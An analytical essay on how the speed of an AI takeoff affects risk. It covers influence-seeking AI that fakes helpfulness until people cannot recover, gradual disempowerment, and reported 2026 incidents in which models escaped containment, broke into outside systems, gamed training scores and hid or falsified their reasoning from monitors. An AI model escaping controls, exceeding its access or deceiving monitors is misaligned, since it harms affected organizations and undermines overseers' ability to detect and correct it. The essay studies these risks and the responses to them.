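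In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals gain ten new ideas a year, so they need three years to catch up. If faster research, most of it public, lets them gain a hundred a year, the same 30 secrets give the project a lead of less than four months. It would need 300 secrets to stay three years ahead. If a project gets most of its ideas from public research, its lead will therefore shrink as research speeds up.

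The correction makes a decisive lead less likely when research is spread across many projects, but it matters less when one project does a large share of the research. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. Christiano had replied to the original argument by agreeing that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could control one through lobbying and manipulation. A commenter added that leaks and espionage might speed up less than AI research, which would make secrets easier to keep than in earlier technological revolutions. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure the effect would be large enough to matter.

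A slow transition gives some protection against one project getting far ahead by luck, but much less against a country or company that already controls a large part of the field.

### Losing control in small steps

Christiano expected a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo did, but he didn't think it would be safe. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control without a single AI system suddenly taking over.

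One argument concerns AI trained on targets that are easy to measure. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is much better at raising a score than at achieving a goal that nobody can score. For example, a police force can train AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. Training it to prevent crimes is harder, because a system that discouraged victims from reporting crimes would get the same score as one that prevented them. At first, people would notice such failures and improve the measures. As AI took over more of the work, its strategies would become too complicated for people to follow, and they would have to rely on other AI systems, trained on other measures, to find the failures.

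Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether AI was doing more damage than ordinary lobbying and mismanagement. A country that stopped using AI would fall behind its rivals. A twenty-year transition would give people more time to improve their measures, but also to become dependent on systems they couldn't replace.

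Christiano's other route ends in a sudden collapse, which could come after many years of apparently successful use. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would have good reason to be helpful, because helpful systems get more responsibility. Rewarding good behaviour therefore wouldn't remove it. It would stop cooperating only when people could no longer recover, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Other automated systems would then fail as conditions moved further from those in their training.

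Christiano suggested that if developers became good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. Politicians would then have little reason to pay for expensive precautions before the first very large failure, which weakens the argument from warnings.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he found it very plausible that it would by default. He saw some reason for hope because developers improve AI by gradually modifying earlier systems, so they might establish good behaviour before any system was sophisticated enough to gain from faking it. He thought the dangers would be greater if progress was fast, but was "scared even if we have several years". His argument shows how a slow takeoff could end in disaster, but is little help in estimating how likely that is.

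### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a jump in AI ability or an AI system that seeks power. People influence institutions through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and also because institutions need their work. Even a king who cared nothing for his farmers and soldiers had to keep them fed to keep his kingdom. The paper argues that this dependence has done much to keep institutions useful to people, and that AI could end it.

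#### The economy

Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and about 60 percent of its output goes to pay workers. People therefore earn most of their money by making things for one another, and companies prosper by providing what people want. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that replaced them. People would also have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI might soon replace, which would make workers easier to replace.

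Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or become richer, perhaps through government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Growth statistics could look excellent in either case.

#### Culture

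Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which has limited how harmful they can become. A belief that led all its followers to stop eating would die out with them. AI systems can create and pass on ideas without human followers, so this limit might no longer apply.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example of a behavior spreading between AI systems. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and these posts became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The personality spread partly because it was easy for AI systems to reproduce. AI could also test millions of messages to find those that best exploit human weaknesses, leaving people less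 time to learn to resist them.

#### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. This gives even dictators a reason to keep some public support. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Oil revenue reduces the need for taxpayers, but AI would also replace officials and soldiers. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on a crowd, which an automated force might obey. Elections could continue, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring voters.

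Using one institution to repair another can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens could still buy what they needed, but they would rely on the government for their living at a time when it no longer needed them.

This kind of disempowerment takes years, because companies and governments have to replace people one role at a time. A four-day takeoff would be over before this disempowerment could happen. The slow adoption that *AI as Normal Technology* predicts would delay it but not necessarily prevent it.

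#### Two replies

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) disputes the conclusion that everyone would lose power. People would still own land, companies and computers after their wages disappeared, and AI could invest their money for them. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. If developers had solved alignment, the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers, and could agree to stop a process that was about to ruin them all. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

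The point about ownership is strong, although it comes from rough notes written after a couple of days' work. Kulveit and colleagues give a more convincing explanation of why wages would fall than of why owners would lose control of their property. Still, most people own too little to live on without a wage, so they could lose nearly all their influence even if a small group of owners kept theirs.

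Davidson also argued that people could deal with gradual disempowerment once it began, when they would understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is much less reassuring if one of the first things people lose is the ability to respond. For example, voters who want to tax AI companies can do so more easily while the government still needs those voters. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if people can tell when they are about to lose the power to act on it.

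Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include many feedback loops that make matters worse and hardly any in which people organize to stop them. Workers, voters and religious groups might resist AI well before they lost the power to do so. Their resistance could slow, redirect or reverse AI's spread in some countries.

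Jedlička suggests that the belief that superintelligence is coming could disrupt society before any superintelligence exists. He calls this a social singularity and compares it to a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He describes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are. A slow transition seems more exposed to this danger than a sudden one, because people would have years to fear the outcome and fight over it.

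### A century of change in twenty years

Even if AI always did what people intended, people might have to make too many important decisions too quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that after AI matches human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. History would take the same course at a faster pace if human thought and government sped up equally, but people can't think ten times as fast, and many institutions have fixed schedules. In 2020, for example, American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because they had to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

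MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the years since 1925 at ten times their speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within a day, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course. In a twenty-year transition containing the same century of progress, events would run five times as fast as normal, and the crisis would still last only about two and a half days.

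The ten-year estimate may well be too short. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for slow experiments and limited equipment by assuming that these would require ten times as much AI research. That assumption holds only if more thinking can make up for missing experiments, which the records of testing and adoption give reason to doubt. But even if the transition took twice as long, their concern about slow decisions would still apply. AI advisers could explain the options faster, but people would still have to decide which advice to trust.

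### How risk adds up over twenty years

A longer transition gives people more time to reduce the danger, but it also exposes them to it for longer. The table starts with a hypothetical 1 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year and compares the total risk if the yearly chance stays the same, falls as people learn, or rises as AI becomes more powerful.

| Yearly chance, starting at 1 percent | Total after 2 years | Total after 10 years | Total after 20 years |
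|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Halves every five years | 2% | 6% | 7% |
| Doubles every five years | 2% | 18% | 65% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. At a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over twenty years is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. If learning gradually halves the yearly chance every five years, the total falls to about 7 percent, most of it in the first ten years. The last row is also a serious possibility. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid burst of new technology to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years.

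Even with learning, the total risk over twenty years is 7 percent, compared with 2 percent over two years. On these figures, the slower transition is safer only if the yearly risk in the two-year transition is more than about 3.6 percent. It could easily be that high, because the same dangerous advances would come closer together.

Some risks come mainly from each new advance, while others build up with each year of living with dangerous technology. Suppose AI goes through twenty advances, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at first, and that people learn enough to halve that chance every five years. The total chance of a catastrophe is about 16 percent if the advances are spread over two years and 7 percent if they are spread over twenty. A slower transition reduces this kind of risk because people have more time to learn between advances. It helps much less with risks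 like nuclear war, which could break out in any year, whether or not anyone has released a new AI model.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models both effects in a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. At that speed, a laboratory uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety. It can slow down by reducing the share for capability research or by pausing.

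*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the cost of a pause in more detail. If safety knowledge reduces the danger at a rate *m* each month, a pause of *δ* months adds as much risk as

(1 − *e*^(−*mδ*))/*m*

months at the level of danger when the pause began. For example, suppose safety research halves the danger every twelve months, so that *m* is about 0.058. A twelve-month pause then adds as much risk as 8.7 months at the starting level, but it halves the danger of everything that follows. If the following takeoff lasts 18 months and learning continues at the same rate, the pause lowers the total risk as long as the takeoff would otherwise have been more than about one and a half times as dangerous per month as the pause.

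That condition is plausible, since a laboratory that has stopped building stronger systems is probably less dangerous than one that hasn't. It is harder to know how much researchers working on safety would learn. They would learn more if the laboratory moved computing power to them during the pause. But if they couldn't make progress without studying stronger systems, *m* would be close to zero, and the pause would add almost twelve months of risk with little benefit. A slower transition also helps only if people act on what they learn.

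### Which dangers depend on speed

Speed affects the risks of unemployment, loss of control, war and concentration of power to very different degrees, so a twenty-year transition might be much safer than a sudden one in one respect and just as dangerous in another.

#### Unemployment

Unemployment is the danger that a slower transition would most clearly reduce. In 1993 Vinge expected "true technological unemployment" to be a sign that the singularity was approaching. If people work for forty years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, or half of them in twenty years. So if AI removed half of all jobs over twenty years, employers could in principle cut those jobs without dismissing anyone. If the same jobs disappeared in one year, nearly all the people doing them would be out of work. Young people would still need another source of income in the slow case, but governments would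 have time to arrange it.

Voters might not see the need for a new system of support until late, because wages could rise for many years first. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model in which wages rise while people do the tasks that machines can't, then collapse before machines can do everything. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from workers losing their jobs to people being unable to afford to live, and recommends concentrating on how society absorbs AI and meets people's needs. Such measures take years, so an early start would matter a lot.

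Unemployment would barely be a separate problem in a hard takeoff, because within days superintelligence would have either solved it or created much worse problems.

#### Loss of control

How much a slower transition reduces the risk of losing control of AI depends on how early the AI's faults show. If weaker systems have the same faults as stronger ones and people can see those faults, a twenty-year transition is much safer than a four-day one, because developers have time to correct the faults before they become dangerous. If a system can hide its faults until people can no longer stop it, the two transitions are much closer in risk. Twenty years would still give researchers more time to invent ways of looking for hidden faults, but they might not know whether those methods worked.

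The public may also get much less warning than the length of the transition suggests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that if laboratories get far ahead of the wider economy, outsiders may see little of what new systems can do until a company releases them. A twenty-year transition could still leave governments only a few months to respond to its most dangerous stage.

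#### War

A very sudden takeoff might be over before rival countries noticed it, whereas a slow one would let them watch the balance of power change for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways this could lead to war. If one nuclear power were about to build effective missile defences, another might attack before it lost the ability to retaliate. If a rival were catching up, a leading country might also attack while it could still win.

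A slow transition would also give countries more time to turn new inventions into arsenals. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. If AI and robots greatly expanded industry, governments could build far more nuclear weapons than they have now, as well as huge numbers of small armed drones.

Countries could use a slower transition for diplomacy and defence. They could stockpile protective equipment against engineered diseases, or agree on limits and ways to check them. In the *AI 2040* proposal, as Lawfare describes it, the United States and China become extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race. A slow transition would probably be safer than a sudden one if they did this, but it could be at least as dangerous if they spent the time arming against each other.

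#### Concentration of power

A small group could use AI to seize power long before anyone built superintelligence. Today's dictators need supporters, who can desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with an automated army and civil service would no longer depend on such supporters. An elected leader could use an automated army to stay in office illegally. Someone at the company that built the army could insert secret instructions into its software, and a foreign enemy could break into it. AI would only have to be good enough to do the work of soldiers and officials, so these dangers might exist for most of a twenty-year transition.

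Slow growth can also produce very unequal results if it continues long enough. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30 percent a year and the other by 15 percent. After two years the faster one is 28 percent larger, and after twenty it is nearly twelve times as large. However, the slower economy would have many years to copy its rival's methods.

Governments could use a slow transition to make it harder for anyone to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many groups access to the best AI. These measures would be much easier to adopt before anyone had gained overwhelming power. After that, extra time would do little to help everyone else, because automated forces could keep the same rulers in place for a very long time.

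## How developers and governments responded to warnings in 2026

A slow transition is safer only if people use the extra time to correct what goes wrong. In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems several times while developers were training or testing the models. The developers published enough dates to show how long they took to notice each failure, stop it and change their rules.

### OpenAI's two pauses

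In early July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, an internal service that the models were misusing failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and later called the incident a "warning shot".

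OpenAI issued another warning on 7 August, saying it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its policy on dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold.

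OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

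The most expensive lasting change was OpenAI's decision to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more than look careful, which it could have done with something much cheaper. The system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

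The delay to Astra itself was short. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and had launched it by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) mentioned the release in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At most five weeks passed between the company's first public warning about the model and its sale. OpenAI added safeguards in that time but didn't wait long to see how well they worked.

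The new monitoring was tested on 20 September, when a research model in training found another gap in its restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person responded three minutes later. The August rules allowed twice as long for detection. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff needed another two and a half hours to end the run by hand, five times as long as the rules allowed for checking an alert.

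OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run instead. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear engineers use, though OpenAI called this an aspiration. By 23 October, the company had decided that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

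OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the full rules on 18 November, 59 days after the escape. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack the containment and look for gaps. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. The system would have removed most of September's delay if people had been ready to give the order, but it doesn't shorten the time they need to decide.

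The rules offer less protection once staff start using a model for ordinary work. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages and source code, and that the company relies more on the model's alignment. The same document acknowledges that alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm during research.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic treated OpenAI's disclosure as a warning about its own models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests and stopped running them on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified the affected organizations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its findings.

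This was a fast response to someone else's accident, but Anthropic had gone about three months without noticing the earliest of the three incidents, which dated from April. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. In August, while preparing records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

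In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and thought its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly kept pursuing their tasks. The company said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

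Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in its published reports on earlier models. This partly supports the argument that problems appear in weaker systems before they become dangerous. But the company's testing before release did not reveal that the faults had become so severe.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and that some of it was still suspended. The company also built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It asked the outside organizations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to isolate their tests, check that each task is solvable, and state clearly what the model may not touch.

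Some evidence suggests that newer models behave better. In one simulated version of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model with the worst record, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result may not apply to real systems. More worryingly, one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal.

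Anthropic had also spent much of the spring on safety. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing a model learn to cheat for higher scores. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. All this happened before anyone knew about the break-ins. The company later admitted that the work had overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by other organizations.

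### Competition and promises to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with some outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes both versions.

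Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

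The argument about competition is reasonable for a long pause, because a careful developer that stopped for two years could lose its influence without making the world's most advanced AI any safer. But OpenAI's pauses later that year show that a developer can stop part of its work for a couple of weeks without waiting for its rivals, though not that it could stop for long enough to solve a difficult alignment problem.

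Even a short pause would also put a developer further behind its rivals as the transition accelerated. On the twenty-year hyperbolic curve, a two-week pause would put an equally matched rival about 0.4 percent ahead when the rival had ten years left, and 46 percent ahead when it had a month left. The pressure to continue would therefore be strongest near the end, when a mistake would probably matter most.

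A joint pause would avoid this problem. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating one with rival companies and backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development until safeguards caught up. Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of that month, Anthropic was calling for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of pacing development as soon as possible.

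Antitrust law may be an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, since competition authorities and courts are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to help by changing developers' incentives and making it easier for developers to monitor one another, and promises detailed proposals for pacing "soon". The companies agreed that somebody should coordinate a slowdown, but this did not lead to a joint pause in 2026.

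### Staff doubts about unreleased models

By late November, people inside the companies were giving a more general warning. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

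The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors. If so, one of the main methods that both companies strengthened after the summer's incidents may become less reliable as models improve. The sources were anonymous and the companies haven't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell how common this is.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company announced a new pause in response. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that this would not make a model safe. The incidents support that point, because they happened before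 release. Keeping models internal would also give the public and governments less warning of what the models could do.

### Governments

The United States government acted quickly when it used an existing power. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

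The 19-day withdrawal shows that a government can take a leading model off the market without waiting for a new law, but it is weak evidence of a system that would work for twenty years. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that, as of early November, officials would not release information about the framework. Developers and the public therefore have little way of knowing what evidence would lead to another withdrawal, or whether this one made anyone safer.

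Controls on release would not have addressed the summer's main danger either. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and Anthropic's four incidents happened in its pre-release tests. To prevent such failures, a government would need to know what happens during training and testing. Developers did not always tell governments promptly, even when a model had affected public systems. In June one of OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, but the authorities learned of it only in September.

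Congress responded more slowly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, six to ten weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not passed by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

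Competition with China also affected the US government's response. In September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Sharing information could still help both countries, but the agreement doesn't commit either to stop developing AI.

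China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). These standards are still only planned, but they could cover training as well as release, which would address a weakness of the American approach.

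### Response times on an accelerating curve

Most of these delays would be harmless early in a twenty-year transition and serious near its end. The table shows how much AI capability would grow during four of these delays on the twenty-year hyperbolic curve, depending on how much time was left when each began.

| Delay | Ten years left | One year left | Three months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days for Anthropic to stop its tests | 0.05% | 0.6% | 2% |
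| 33 days for OpenAI to announce training without internet access | 0.9% | 10% | 57% |
| 59 days for OpenAI to publish its full rules | 1.6% | 19% | 183% |
| About seven months for Anthropic to find the January incident | 6% | 140% | Transition already over |

With ten years left, developers who took seven months to notice a fault would still be dealing with much the same AI. With three months left, a company that took 59 days to write new rules would be applying them to AI nearly three times as capable as the system that prompted them. In a takeoff lasting 100 hours, almost half the time would have passed before Anthropic stopped its tests. AI could speed up some of this work, as it did when Anthropic used Claude to search its records, but only if people could trust that AI.

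Finding the failures sometimes took much longer than responding to them, so faster detection may help more than faster decisions. OpenAI's 15-minute alert in September suggests that developers can greatly improve detection within a few months. The known cases may give too favourable an impression, though, because they include only failures that someone found and disclosed. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had tried to hide their actions, and a model that tried to would be harder to catch.

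A handful of cases from one year can't show how the same institutions would perform over twenty years. Companies might get better with practice, and governments might replace improvised orders with settled law. Both might also get used to incidents that do little damage, and companies might decide that they can't keep using a fifth more computing power for monitoring while a competitor uses none. Anthropic's original promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years.
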